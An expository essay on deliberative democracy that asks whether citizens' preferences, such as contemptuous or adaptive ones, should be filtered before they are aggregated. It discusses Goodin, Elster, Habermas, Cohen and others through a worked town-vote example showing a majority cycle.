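# Deliberation as a Filter on Preferences Before They Are Aggregated

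## Why preferences might be filtered before they are counted

In democratic decisions, people usually discuss what to do and then vote. Deliberation is discussion in which people offer and weigh reasons for a collective decision. Some democratic theorists hold that citizens' preferences should go through public deliberation before they are counted, so that demands nobody can defend to others are dropped or changed. They worry that a vote that merely adds up what people want will also count preferences that come from prejudice, spite or resignation.

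### Preferences, aggregation and the majority cycle

Voting theorists use "preference" to mean a person's ranking of options, whatever the motive behind it. A choice is only evidence of a preference, and sometimes poor evidence. For example, the political theorist Robert Goodin argues in *Liberalism and the best-judge principle* (1995) that smokers' repeated failed attempts to quit reveal more about what they want than the cigarettes they keep buying.

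Aggregation means combining many people's preferences into one collective ranking or choice, for example by voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the standard framework. Each person has an ordering of the options that is complete (it covers every pair, with ties allowed) and transitive (someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z). A profile lists everyone's orderings, and an aggregation rule assigns a collective ranking to each profile. Under pairwise majority voting, for example, the group ranks x at least as high as y if at least as many people prefer x to y as prefer y to x. The framework doesn't include people's reasons for their preferences, so two people who prefer x to y for opposite reasons supply the same input about that pair.

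Suppose a town's 100 voters must decide whether to turn an empty building into a shelter for homeless people, a library or a car park. Thirty-five rank the car park first, then the library, then the shelter. Thirty-three rank the shelter first, then the car park, then the library. The other thirty-two rank the library first, then the shelter, then the car park. In head-to-head votes, the car park beats the library by 68 to 32, the library beats the shelter by 67 to 33, and the shelter beats the car park by 65 to 35. Majority voting therefore produces no coherent ranking for the town, even though each voter has one.

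Theorists call this a majority cycle, a pattern the French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet described in 1785. Whatever the town builds, about two-thirds of the residents would have preferred one particular alternative. If the council votes between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the agenda picks the building. Cycles cannot occur when rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be arranged in one line so that each resident likes an option less the further it is from their favorite in either direction, but the town's rankings don't fit any such arrangement.

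The economist Kenneth Arrow later showed that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. He proved that, with three or more options, no aggregation rule can meet all five of these conditions: accept every possible profile of individual rankings, always produce a complete and transitive collective ranking, rank one option above another whenever everyone does, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and give nobody dictatorial power. The first condition matters here because it requires the rule to accept spiteful rankings on the same terms as all others.

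### Preferences with no claim on the count

Suppose that 15 of the 35 residents who put the shelter last do so out of contempt for homeless people. Their ballots are formally valid, but many people would say that contempt is no reason for the town to do anything.

Critics of utilitarianism, the theory that ranks outcomes by the total welfare or satisfaction in them, have long made a similar complaint. *Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 1995) begins with the objection that nobody could distinguish a starving person's meal from a sadist's indulgence by utility alone. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, recounts the economist Amartya Sen's more careful version. In one society, the government moves wealth from a richer person to a poorer one. In another, it lets the poorer person torture the richer one, and the torturer enjoys it. Sen stipulates that each person has the same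 utility in both societies. Anyone who thinks the two societies differ morally must therefore consider something besides the amount of utility.

The philosopher R. M. Hare replied that such cases are unrealistic because no actual sadist or Nazi wants his victims' suffering intensely enough to outweigh it. Chang points out that even weak preferences can outweigh the suffering if enough people hold them. If each of n bigots gains g from a cruel policy and each of m victims loses h, the policy increases total satisfaction whenever n × g exceeds m × h, which happens for any positive g if n is large enough. Chang adds that the more ordinary danger is that counting intolerant satisfactions might tip close decisions, such as those over segregation or immigration. The town faces a close decision of this kind.

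The economist John Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, accepted the complaint and amended the theory. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he first replaces people's manifest preferences, which may rest on factual error or a passing emotion, with the "true" preferences they would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully. He then excludes even true preferences that express sadism, envy, resentment or malice. In his view, a person who holds such preferences stays in the moral community, "but not with his whole personality".

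That qualification affects how much of each ballot the town clerk should discard. If the clerk throws out all fifteen ballots, those voters also lose their say between the car park and the library, where contempt plays no part. It would be more precise to remove only their low ranking of the shelter. The table gives the head-to-head results under each method.

| Contest | All 100 ballots | 15 ballots struck whole | Only the 15 rankings of S struck |
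|---|---|---|---|
| Car park v. library | 68–32 | 53–32 | 68–32 |
| Library v. shelter | 67–33 | 52–33 | 52–33 |
| Shelter v. car park | 65–35 | 65–20 | 65–20 |

The cycle remains under both treatments, because contempt and incoherence are separate problems and fixing one need not fix the other. Filtering can still change what the town builds. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins, the car park leads with 35. If the clerk discards the fifteen ballots entirely, the shelter wins with 33 to the library's 32 and the car park's 20. If the clerk removes only the contemptuous part and counts the fifteen for the car park, those voters' favourite of the two remaining options, the car park wins.

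Defects other than malice might also disqualify a preference. In *The Market and the Forum*, the social theorist Elster separates preferences that are objectionable for their content, such as spiteful and sadistic ones, from preferences that lack autonomy because of how they came about. His standard example of the second kind is the fox who decides that the grapes are sour because he cannot reach them. In the town, a homeless resident might rank the shelter low after years of learning not to hope for one. Such adaptive preferences wrong nobody else, so the reason for discounting them has to be concern for the person who holds them.

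Adaptive preferences are also hard to detect. In the essay *Sour grapes*, Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning by asking whether the old preference would return if the old circumstances did. A farm labourer who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have learned something or merely got used to it. Elster warns that the test is imperfect because addiction can also change preferences irreversibly. Ballots don't contain this information, so the clerk would need to know each voter's history.

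### Input filters and output filters

A society might stop objectionable preferences from doing harm at two points. What Goodin calls an output filter removes certain options from consideration whatever people prefer, as constitutional rights do. A legal right to emergency shelter, for example, might oblige the town to build the shelter regardless of the vote. An input filter excludes certain classes of preference from the count, as when the clerk strikes contemptuous rankings.

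Removing an option is an output filter even if the town does it before anyone votes, because contempt would still shape how people rank the remaining options. Removing every option that might arouse contempt would not solve the problem either. Taking the shelter off the ballot would silence the fifteen on that subject, but it would also deprive thirty-three residents of their first choice.

On Chang's account, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguishes personal preferences, about one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, about what other people should get. Dworkin thinks external preferences should not count, but he sees that a vote cannot separate the two. He therefore prefers rights as a practical remedy, because they block decisions that external preferences are likely to have produced.

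Goodin has two objections to this strategy. The first is that the protected sphere is hard to define. If it covers actions that affect nobody else, it is empty, since every action affects someone. If it covers actions that infringe nobody's rights, it cannot explain why people have those rights. He finds more promise in grounding rights in respect for persons, which leads to his second objection. People show respect and disrespect through their attitudes and motives as well as their deeds, so a state that counts degrading preferences and then uses rights to veto the result has already treated the desire to humiliate someone as a reason to do it. Only an input filter keeps that desire out of the calculation.

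The argument's reach depends on what counting involves. In a secret ballot nobody announces a motive. The clerk sees only that the fifteen ranked the options P, L, S, and it is difficult to see how that insults anyone. The insult becomes plain when a councillor publicly cites the contempt as a reason. Goodin's proposal fits this reading. He would extend the rules that stop legislators insulting one another to protect citizens too, which would keep openly racist justifications out of parliamentary debate. He concedes that racist measures could still pass and that representatives' votes could still follow their constituents' wishes exactly. The proposal regulates what an institution officially acknowledges and does not change how votes are counted. His argument from dignity thus supports keeping contempt out of the public record better than it supports discarding the fifteen ballots. People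 threatened by the outcome would still want rights, and Goodin accepts output filters as a second line of defence.

Rights can also conflict logically with unfiltered preferences. In Sen's example, as described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two men, Lewd and Prude, disagree about who should read a controversial novel. Lewd's first choice is that Prude reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody reads it. Prude's first choice is that nobody reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that Lewd reads it. If each man has the right to decide about his own reading, "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads", and "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so respecting their unanimous preference creates a cycle.

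Some theorists respond by counting only preferences that do not meddle in another person's private sphere. Leaving out what each man wants the other to do removes the cycle and ranks Lewd reading first, nobody reading second, and Prude reading last. But in their original rankings, both men prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading.

### Five grounds for laundering

Goodin calls the removal of objectionable preferences before a collective decision "laundering". Laundering requires a principle for choosing which preferences to remove, and Goodin wants one that a utilitarian can accept. He therefore looks within people's own preferences, broadly understood, for reasons to set some of them aside. He offers five, some of which apply more widely than others.

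The least contentious reason is that people's choices sometimes don't reflect their preferences. People may lack information, fail to foresee what they will later want, or be swayed by how a question is framed. Everyone may try to evade the taxes that pay for roads and sewers, yet prefer a town where everyone pays, themselves included, to one without sewers. An official who acts on that preference rather than on the evasion gives them more of what they want. But this reason doesn't apply to the fifteen, whose ballots accurately reflect their wishes.

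Reciprocal forbearance is more promising. People often agree not to harm one another, each giving up an advantage if the others do too, and Goodin suggests that they can treat meddlesome preferences in the same way. I stop trying to regulate your religion, and you stop trying to regulate mine. The agreement may be explicit, implicit or even hypothetical, but it depends on each side being exposed to the other's interference. A resident who will never need a shelter, and who expects never to need the forbearance of those who do, gains nothing from it. The people most likely to need forbearance are therefore the least likely to get it this way, and Goodin admits that the protection of "persistent minorities" must rest on moral principles that the majority has internalized.

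Another reason to filter preferences is that people sometimes have explicit preferences about their preferences. If someone feels contempt but wishes he didn't, his own wish gives the clerk a reason to ignore the contempt. But if preferences differ only in strength, strong contempt should outweigh a faint wish to be rid of it. Goodin replies that the wish has special standing because it is part of the person's self-image, or of what he values rather than what merely moves him. This reply has some force when a resident is ashamed of his prejudice, but it gives the clerk no reason to ignore the prejudice of a resident who is proud of it.

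Goodin's boldest argument concerns implicit preferences about preferences, which a person's other wants logically commit him to even if he does not acknowledge them. His example, adapted from Hegel's account of master and slave, is a sadist who enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog, but only because society recognizes the man's greater dignity. If public policy reduced men to the level of beasts, as the sadist wants, kicking them would lose its special appeal. His cruelty therefore presupposes that public policy upholds human dignity, and an official who upholds it despite his objections still serves his deeper preference.

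The argument is ingenious, but it proves less than it seems to. The sadist needs society to go on honouring people in general, but it could do that and still make a private exception for him. A regime that proclaimed everyone's dignity and ignored his torturing someone would suit him. The argument also assumes that hostile people enjoy their victim's standing, when some simply want the victim gone. Chang cites Bernard Williams's case of a majority that finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable and wants to remove it. Removal would not disappoint such people, nor would it disappoint residents who would rather not see homeless people near the town hall. Even where the argument succeeds, it protects the victim for the sake of the sadist's enjoyment, so the protection would lapse if his tastes changed.

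Goodin's remaining ground depends on why anyone aggregates preferences, rather than on anything inside the individual. Following Harsanyi, Goodin argues that a decision-maker cares about satisfying other people's preferences out of human sympathy, and sympathy cannot require her to help people cause needless suffering, however many of them there are. This deals with the proud bigot, the exempted sadist and Williams's majority, even if none of them has second thoughts. It also excludes no one entirely, since Goodin notes that everyone's preferences count, though perhaps not all of each person's preferences do.

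This argument depends on a moral premise that others may reject. Someone who values voting because it gives each person an equal say, with or without sympathy, will see the exclusion as a loss of that say. Chang reports that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar objection to Dworkin, arguing that ignoring people's external preferences undercounts those people. Chang thinks that equal concern for everyone justifies the exclusion, but he grants that one can, without contradiction, judge a political view false and still count the preferences of those who hold it.

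The choice of premise also determines how much the filter removes. Dworkin's rule removes benevolent external preferences along with hostile ones. Many of the thirty-three residents who put the shelter first presumably have homes and want the shelter for other people's sake, so applying Dworkin's rule strictly could remove most of the shelter's support. A filter that removes malice but keeps sympathy would count those votes. The ballots can't show which filter is right, so someone has to choose one and defend the choice to the residents who lose by it.

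### Exclusion, self-censorship and transformation

Many people are wary of filtering preferences because it requires someone to judge them, and this concern shapes Elster's approach. He argues that social choice theory confuses the market with the forum, his term for the setting of public political debate. A consumer chooses between options that differ only in how they affect her, so there is a case for taking her wants as they come. A citizen's choice also affects other people, who may object if defective preferences govern it. Elster acknowledges that defenders of aggregation can reply that the only alternative to counting preferences as they stand is censorship or paternalism, and that power-seekers would turn any such system to their own ends.

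Elster finds two assumptions in that answer, that censorship is the only alternative and that it is always objectionable. He credits Goodin with challenging the second. He tests the first against the views of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which he says he presents in "somewhat stylized" form. In this version, politics should change people's preferences through public debate, rather than aggregate or filter the ones they already have, until those preferences are informed and take account of others. Ideally, everyone would agree and there would be nothing left to aggregate.

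The contempt of the fifteen residents could therefore drop out of the decision in three ways. The first is exclusion, where they rank the shelter out of contempt and the clerk discounts that ranking. The second is self-censorship, where they keep their contempt to themselves and talk only about parking at the town meeting. They may still put the shelter last in the polling booth, and that ranking would be fully counted without anyone knowing the reason for it. The third is transformation, where they stop feeling contempt and rank the shelter afresh, so their ballots no longer reflect it.

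Goodin's laundering and the change of preferences that Elster attributes to Habermas are thus different operations. Laundering leaves the resident's outlook as it was and limits which of his preferences reach the decision. An official may do this, or the resident may do it himself, as Goodin expects of people who speak as citizens. Elster's summary of Goodin mentions only this self-censorship, although the five grounds would also allow officials to ignore preferences. Transformation changes the outlook itself, and every preference then counts in full. The two operations also need different defences. An official who excludes a preference owes the resident a justification, because he still holds it but it no longer counts in the decision. If discussion has changed his mind, there is no exclusion to justify, but it matters whether reasons or pressure changed it.

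People may first withhold a preference and later change it, which is one reason writers conflate the two. Elster describes entering a public debate as a kind of self-censorship, and on the view he reconstructs, people who keep speaking for the common good eventually come to care about it. But if people don't voice selfish preferences at a meeting, that isn't evidence that their preferences have changed.

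Elster also doubts that transforming preferences could ever replace voting. Discussion takes time, and time is often shortest on the issues that matter most. Whenever it runs out before everyone agrees, someone has to aggregate the preferences that remain. In the town, even if the fifteen lose their contempt and adopt any new rankings they like, the car park still beats the library with at least 53 votes, the library beats the shelter with at least 52, and the shelter beats the car park with at least 65, so the cycle remains.

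## The test a reason must pass in Habermas and Cohen

Habermas proposes a test of whether a rule deserves people's acceptance. He applies its strictest form only to moral questions and leaves room for compromise and majority votes elsewhere. His view is therefore more modest than Elster's simplified version of it, in which public debate is expected to continue until everybody wants the same thing. The American political philosopher Joshua Cohen used a related idea to describe how citizens of an ideal democracy would decide things together. Both philosophers start with the people who will have to live under a decision and ask what reasons anyone could give them for accepting it.

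### Habermas's two principles

Habermas uses "discourse" to mean an argument about whether a disputed claim is justified. A practical discourse is one about what to do. Under his discourse principle, a norm, or general rule of action, can claim validity only if everyone it concerns could agree to it as a participant in a practical discourse (Habermas, 1998).

Because the principle is about what people *could* agree to, neither a unanimous show of hands nor one stubborn objector settles whether a norm is valid. It also matters that they agree "as participants". A resident who votes against a norm and refuses to discuss it has rejected it without giving anyone grounds to doubt it.

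The principle replaces Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tells a person to act only on principles she could will everyone to follow. She can apply Kant's test alone, by imagining herself in other people's situations. Habermas thinks this works only where people's lives and interests are fairly similar. Where they are not, each person has to test the norm from their own understanding of themselves and the world. A homeowner who imagines needing a shelter may suppose that a warm bed matters most, while someone who has slept in doorways may care more about whether the staff make everyone leave at seven in the morning.

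For moral questions, Habermas adds a universalization principle. A moral norm is valid if everyone concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, the effects that general observance of it would foreseeably have on each person's interests and values. The word "jointly" makes this demanding, because each person must be able to accept the consequences for everyone, not only for herself. For example, a norm might let a town refuse a homeless shelter whenever the neighbours object. A neighbour would happily accept what this does for him, but the norm passes only if he and the person who sleeps outside as a result could both accept what it does to her.

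Habermas's principle explicitly mentions interests and values, so people's wants are part of what they discuss, and he doesn't ask people to set them aside.

Habermas also lists four conditions that a discourse has to meet. Nobody who could make a relevant contribution may be excluded. Everyone must have an equal chance to speak. Speakers must mean what they say. There must be no coercion, from outside or within the discussion, so that only the better reasons move people to say yes or no. No town meeting fully meets these conditions, but Habermas claims that people who seriously try to convince one another already assume them. It would be odd for a councillor to say, "We convinced ourselves that the car park was right by locking out everyone who disagreed", because locking people out undermines the claim to have been convinced.

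This argument may show that people who argue in good faith commit themselves to certain rules while they are arguing, but it doesn't apply to people who never try to argue. A council that simply orders the builders in, without ever meaning to convince anyone, hasn't contradicted itself. Habermas needs another reason why the council ought to argue at all, and the need to justify laws to those who must obey them is more promising than the logic of argument.

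### Which disputes need everyone's agreement

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), his main work on law and democracy, Habermas distinguishes several kinds of political question. Pragmatic questions concern the best means to an aim people already have. Ethical questions, in his special sense, concern who the members of a community are and how they want to live together. Moral questions concern what is equally good for everyone. Where interests conflict and neither a shared value nor a moral principle settles the matter, he allows the parties to bargain.

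| Kind of dispute | Example in the town | What supports a claim | Whose agreement matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Would more parking bring in more shoppers? | Evidence about means and costs | People who share the aim |
| Ethical | What kind of town do we want to be? | The town's history and values, critically examined | Members of the community |
| Moral | Do we owe homeless people a shelter? | Equal regard for everyone's interests | Everyone affected |
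| Bargaining | How much of the building goes to parking and how much to books? | Each side's interests, under fair terms | Each party, for its own reasons |

The column on agreement matters for people sleeping rough who aren't on the town's electoral roll. If the shelter raises a question about the town's identity, the residents can discuss it among themselves. If it raises a moral question, the people who would use the shelter have to be able to accept the answer, whether or not they count as residents. Habermas gives moral questions priority because a community's self-image can't justify treating people unjustly.

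Habermas departs furthest from Elster's stylized account in his treatment of bargaining. He allows parties to a bargain to pursue their own interests, use promises and threats, and accept the same deal for different reasons. A shopkeeper might agree to put a library upstairs because he gets parking downstairs, without coming to care about books. Habermas asks that the rules give everyone an equal chance to take part and to put pressure on the others. He also asks that the deal leave everyone better off than no deal would, exclude free riders, and not exploit anyone who puts in more than she gets out. The discourse principle thus applies to the rules of the bargaining, and the parties need not defend their wants.

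Habermas also accepts that people have to vote when time runs out, and he treats a majority decision as an interim result that the losers can keep contesting. Elster's essay came out in 1986, six years before *Between Facts and Norms*, which partly explains why the two accounts differ. Elster is partly right, though, because Habermas does hold that on moral questions a valid norm is one that everyone could accept for the same reasons.

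His scheme therefore depends heavily on how people classify a dispute. A shopkeeper may say that the building is a matter for bargaining, like any other town property, while the shelter's supporters call it a matter of justice. Treating it as a matter for bargaining would hurt homeless people because they have little to trade. *Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy* (1998) argues more generally that people with less bargaining power have to settle for less, so a society based on bargaining lets class position and natural talent determine how people's lives go. Habermas answers that the parties must first discuss whether a moral principle or a common interest is at stake, and may bargain only if they find neither. That protects the shelter as long as the residents can agree on which questions are moral. If they can't, they must also argue about whether the building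 is a moral question, and Habermas has no separate procedure for settling that.

### Cohen's ideal procedure

Cohen describes deliberative democracy as an association of equal citizens who justify its terms to one another through public argument. In his definition, which Peter quotes in *Deliberative democracy*, these citizens regard their basic institutions as legitimate insofar as the institutions provide a framework for free public deliberation. In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, Cohen (1989) develops this into an ideal procedure that real institutions should copy as far as they can.

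Deliberation in this procedure is free. The participants consider themselves bound only by its results and by the conditions that make it possible, so nobody can end the discussion by pointing out that the town has always had a car park there. They also treat having reached a decision this way as sufficient reason to comply with it.

Deliberation is reasoned, in that people have to state their reasons for supporting or opposing a proposal and expect those reasons, rather than their power, to decide its fate. Cohen adds that a group may reject a proposal because nobody has defended it with acceptable reasons, even if somebody could have. Suppose there is a good case for the car park based on access for disabled shoppers, but its supporters talk only about their own convenience. The other residents may reject the proposal based on the arguments they heard.

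The participants are equal both formally and substantively. Formally, each can put items on the agenda, propose solutions and offer reasons, and each has an equal voice in the decision. Substantively, wealth and power don't affect anyone's chance to contribute. Except for the rights that free deliberation requires, existing property rights don't bind the participants, who can discuss whether those rights are justified.

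Lastly, the participants aim at consensus, so they look for reasons that will persuade everyone committed to acting on the results of free and reasoned discussion among equals. Cohen concedes that they may not find any, even under ideal conditions, in which case they vote under some form of majority rule. He expects such a vote to come out differently from one among people who never looked for shared reasons.

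Cohen agrees with Habermas on a good deal and borrows his phrase about the force of the better argument, but they differ about bargaining. In the 1989 essay, Cohen follows the philosopher John Rawls in rejecting a politics of fair bargaining among interest groups as unsuited to a just society, so he provides no separate process in which the shopkeeper can simply press his interests. Cohen also sees deliberation as something members of a continuing association do together, whereas Habermas's moral test extends to anyone a norm affects.

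### Why a bare preference is not enough

A bare preference is the fact that someone wants something, offered without any further reason. Cohen argues in five steps that a bare preference can't justify a proposal in deliberation.

1. A resident's wish for a car park is reason enough for her to propose one.
2. The decision will bind the other residents, and she has to win them over with reasons because the procedure rules out using power.
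3. The others have different aims and values, and her wish doesn't by itself advance any of them.
4. She therefore can't expect them to regard her wish as a sufficient reason to agree.
5. She needs a further consideration that they could accept, given their own aims and their commitment to deciding as equals.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which symmetry supports. If her wanting a car park gave others sufficient reason to agree to one, their wanting a shelter would give her sufficient reason to agree to that. Everyone would then have sufficient reason to agree to incompatible plans for the same building. She could avoid this by claiming that her wishes matter more than other people's, but the others have no reason to accept that claim either.

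Cohen's argument implies that the resident must give a reason beyond "I want it" to make her case. He doesn't show that a wish has no weight, and a kind neighbour may well regard it as a small point in the plan's favour.

Cohen adds the psychological claim that someone committed to justifying her proposals may stop wanting one of them, or want it less, if she finds that she has no persuasive reason for it. His example is the desire to be richer come what may. A person can't defend a tax policy to others by citing that desire. If she keeps looking for a defence they could accept, her desire may turn into a wish for as much wealth as other citizens find acceptable.

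This claim could be false even if the argument about reasons is sound. A resident might see that her neighbours have no reason to share her wish and still have it. Cohen says only that the preference may change, and he assumes that people expect deliberation to govern what happens and that they can't protect their wealth by other means. The town's secret ballot gives residents other means. If the fifteen contemptuous residents know they can sit through the meeting and then vote as they please, they lose very little by failing to find a reason.

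### Three speakers at the town meeting

Suppose one resident says "I want parking", a second says "parking keeps my shop open", and a third says "I do not want those people here".

The first speaker has stated a bare preference. In Habermas's moral discourse, the others learn something about her interests from this, which they should consider, but it gives them no reason to think a car park is fair to everyone. She needn't say any more in a bargain, but Cohen would ask her to continue. She might add that the bus stops running at six and she works until eight, and the others could then discuss the bus.

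The shopkeeper has given a reason, though part of it is still private. His claim that parking brings in trade is a pragmatic one, and the others can check it by finding out how his customers travel. They can also ask why they should care about his shop in particular. If it is the only grocer within walking distance of the old people's flats, his interest coincides with theirs. If there are five grocers on the street, he is mainly asking the town to protect his income. He can still legitimately raise this, since anyone can see that losing a livelihood is a serious harm, but it may not outweigh someone's need for a bed. Later theorists disagree about whether claims like his belong in deliberation at all, but neither Habermas's test nor Cohen's excludes them merely because the speaker would benefit.

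The third speaker also reports a preference, and the bare-preference argument applies to it exactly as it does to the first speaker's. The two differ in how they can answer when the others ask why. The first speaker can usually find something to add. If the third speaker adds that he is worried about noise at night, he has changed his claim to one that the town can address with closing times or a warden. If his objection really is to homeless people as such, he has to ask them to accept that their presence is a harm because of who they are, which they can't do while regarding themselves as his equals. The proposal fails Habermas's principle because they couldn't jointly accept its effects, and it fails Cohen's because it denies some participants equal standing.

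So the commitment to equality excludes contempt, and the point about bare preferences only exposes it. A person who rejects equality could follow Cohen's five steps, agree that others need not share his wish, and still see no reason to give it up.

Contemptuous residents may also give the shopkeeper's reason. Habermas's sincerity condition forbids this, but nobody at the meeting can see whether they are sincere. The council can test them by offering an equally convenient site for the same number of spaces. The shopkeeper should then be content to let the shelter have the building, and a resident who still objects probably had some other reason. This test doesn't always work, because sites are rarely equivalent and a resident may have sincere doubts about the new one.

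### Is a strong preference a reason?

A defender of aggregation can accept Cohen's five steps and still object to how he uses them. No single wish obliges everyone else to agree, but each may be a reason of limited weight, and it is natural to add such reasons up. Some people also care far more than others. If a resident badly wants parking and her opponents barely mind, it seems callous to tell her that her feelings are irrelevant, since ignoring her wish will frustrate her and frustration is unpleasant whatever its cause.

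Ordinary voting is open to this complaint too. Elster points out that rankings don't show how strongly anyone feels. Trading votes across issues captures some of this, but has drawbacks. The appeal to intensity is therefore an argument for learning more about people than their ballots show, and one way to do that is to ask them why they care so much.

Their answers also show that more than intensity matters. Suppose a wheelchair user wants the car park because she can't shop without a nearby space, and a collector wants it just as strongly to display his vintage cars in the town centre. Most people would think the wheelchair user has the better claim. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defended this judgement in *Preference and Urgency* (1975) with the case of a man who would go without decent food to build a monument to his god. Despite his devotion, he has a weaker claim to other people's help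 with the monument than he would have to their help in getting enough to eat. On this view, the residents should weigh the wheelchair user's need, and the strength of her preference is evidence of that need.

The aggregative democrat is right that the collector still loses something if the town ignores him. A decent neighbour can accept the reason "It would make me very happy and hardly burden you", and nothing in Cohen's argument rules it out.

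The fifteen would be frustrated to see a shelter open. If frustration counts simply because it is frustration, then by Chang's arithmetic enough people like them could outweigh the homeless residents' need for the shelter. Someone who wants to avoid that result must say that some frustrations matter less because of what they are about, and then he too is examining the reasons behind preferences. A strict aggregator can refuse to do this and accept the result. Neither Habermas nor Cohen can prove him inconsistent, but they can say that if a homeless resident asks why other people's dislike of her should keep her on the street, he can only tell her how many of them there are.

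Frustration can also come into the discussion as a prediction. If the police expect vandalism at the shelter, the council has a practical reason to plan for it. But residents who threaten the vandalism and then cite it as a reason to build elsewhere are using coercion, which *Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy* excludes from legitimate persuasion.

Saward (2000), in *Less than meets the eye*, defends aggregation on different grounds. He holds that treating citizens equally means letting them vote for the outcomes they prefer in an open society, and that deliberation is useful but secondary. He also asks deliberative theorists whether a decision could be democratically legitimate without a fair popular vote. If they say no, they undermine their claim that deliberation produces legitimacy. If they say yes, it is hard to see why their theory is democratic.

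Cohen can answer no without giving up much. He already requires an equal voice in the decision, and a vote may be necessary for legitimacy without being sufficient. The American theorists Gutmann and Thompson argue in *What Deliberative Democracy Means* that majority support for a policy is not by itself the reason that officials owe to the people it binds. In the town, the library beats the shelter by 67 to 33. From that count, the shelter's supporters learn which side won, and perhaps why they should put up with the result, but not why 67 people should have preferred the library.

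Saward's dilemma is a bigger problem for the wording of Cohen's main principle, which makes an outcome legitimate if and only if it could be the object of "free and reasoned agreement among equals". The principle doesn't mention a vote or even an actual discussion, so taken literally it would let a wise official work out alone what equals would agree to and announce it. Cohen plainly doesn't want this, since he lets a group reject a proposal that somebody could have defended but nobody did. Saward suspects that general, inclusive deliberation makes sense only as a hypothesis, and that it tacitly depends on Rawls's "original position", a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. *Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy* takes the opposite view and prefers dialogue to Rawls's method because real agreements,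 unlike imaginary ones, can create obligations. Cohen's position is stronger if people use what equals could agree to as a standard for criticizing a real discussion, and the discussion and vote remain necessary.

Sometimes the two sides need not disagree. Suppose the residents have to choose a colour for the building's front door. Nobody's needs or standing depend on it, and everyone can accept "most of us like green" as a reason, because it gives each person's taste the same weight. In this case the deliberative test supports counting bare preferences. The choice between a library and a car park may be partly like this once the residents have dealt with the claims of need. The residents can therefore use the test to decide when adding up preferences is fair.

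### What institutions would have to provide

Cohen thinks institutions must give people some grounds for confidence that reasons will affect how officials use power, though he doesn't expect any legislature or town meeting to reproduce his ideal procedure exactly. *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (Crooked Timber, 2009) lists three requirements. People need freedom of expression and association, or they will lack relevant information. Power must not be grossly unequal, because that undermines confidence that reasoning will prevail. And the parties must not be able to easily escape the result. For example, a firm that can move its investment elsewhere at little cost is unlikely to submit to a reasoned discussion of labour standards with its workers.

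The town could face the same difficulty. If its largest employer says it will leave unless the council builds the car park, the other residents have a powerful incentive to agree, but no reason to think the car park is fair. The council can't easily ignore the threat, because the jobs are real. Removing the threat would require limiting the firm's power to leave or making the town less dependent on it, which a better-run meeting would not do.

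Material inequality affects discussion even if nobody makes a threat. *Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy* argues that democratic deliberation requires roughly equal material well-being, because wealthy groups can otherwise drown out everyone else without censoring anybody. For practical reasons, it also holds that discussion shouldn't take up so much time that people neglect everything else, and that citizens can set a society's broad aims while experts handle matters that require special knowledge.

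In the 1989 essay, Cohen relies on publicly funded political parties to provide open-ended arenas for debating the common good. Saward replies that parties represent their members and act on sectional interests, so only the single party of a one-party state could do what Cohen asks of parties. That seems too strong, because two partisan lawyers can give a jury a fuller picture than either would alone, and competing parties might do the same for voters. Saward is more convincing when he observes that the associations and informal groups that deliberative theorists favour usually can't decide policy and don't represent the population.

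Habermas partly answers this with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* calls his two-level model of democratic deliberation. Informal discussion in associations and the media brings problems and arguments to public attention, and elected bodies turn some of them into law. The informal groups don't have to be representative because they don't make the decision. A homeless people's association can publicize the conditions in the town's doorways while the council remains responsible for the budget. The model is weakest where the two levels connect, since a council can let the association speak and then ignore it.

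Saward also asks how close a real procedure has to come to the ideal before its results are legitimate. Procedures vary in who takes part, how long they last, which issues they cover and how people discuss them, and he doubts that anyone could combine all this into an agreed scale. In the town, the council might hold one short meeting that homeless residents attend or a month of hearings that they miss. Cohen doesn't say how much extra time would make up for their absence, so people who dislike the result can always find some way the process fell short. They could still agree that a short meeting without the homeless residents would be worse than either, and a council often needs only such comparisons to decide how to improve its procedures. It is harder to decide whether residents must accept a decision the council has already made, because that requires a threshold, and Cohen doesn't supply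 one.

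## Reciprocity, provisional conclusions and who decides what is reasonable

Cohen does not say how good a procedure must be before residents have to accept its result. That question is less pressing for Gutmann and Thompson, because they treat every result as open to later challenge. They also specify what a resident must offer the people she hopes the result will bind. Their critics ask who decides whether an offer is reasonable, and suspect that somebody has usually decided before the meeting opens.

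### What reciprocity asks of a reason

Reciprocity requires citizens to justify laws to one another in mutually acceptable terms. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Gutmann and Thompson hold that these justifications appeal to principles that people looking for fair terms of cooperation could not reasonably reject. Neither the national interest nor majority support is a sufficient justification on its own, since someone can still ask why she should bear the burden.

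A reason can be acceptable in this sense even if many people reject it. Gutmann and Thompson (2002), in *Pourquoi la démocratie délibérative est-elle différente ?*, say that both sides in the abortion debate can justify their views from the standpoint of reciprocity, though neither persuades the other. They call this a deliberative disagreement. They see a dispute over racial segregation as different because people seeking fair terms can reasonably reject the segregationist's position. Reciprocity thus rules out some positions, but citizens still have to vote on the ones that remain.

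The two theorists compare reciprocity in politics to replication in science. A researcher who claims a discovery has to let others reproduce it, and a citizen who claims that a law is just has to let others examine her argument. Once enough people have tested a claim, they can stop, so nobody needs to keep checking the law of gravity or debate equal protection of the laws every year.

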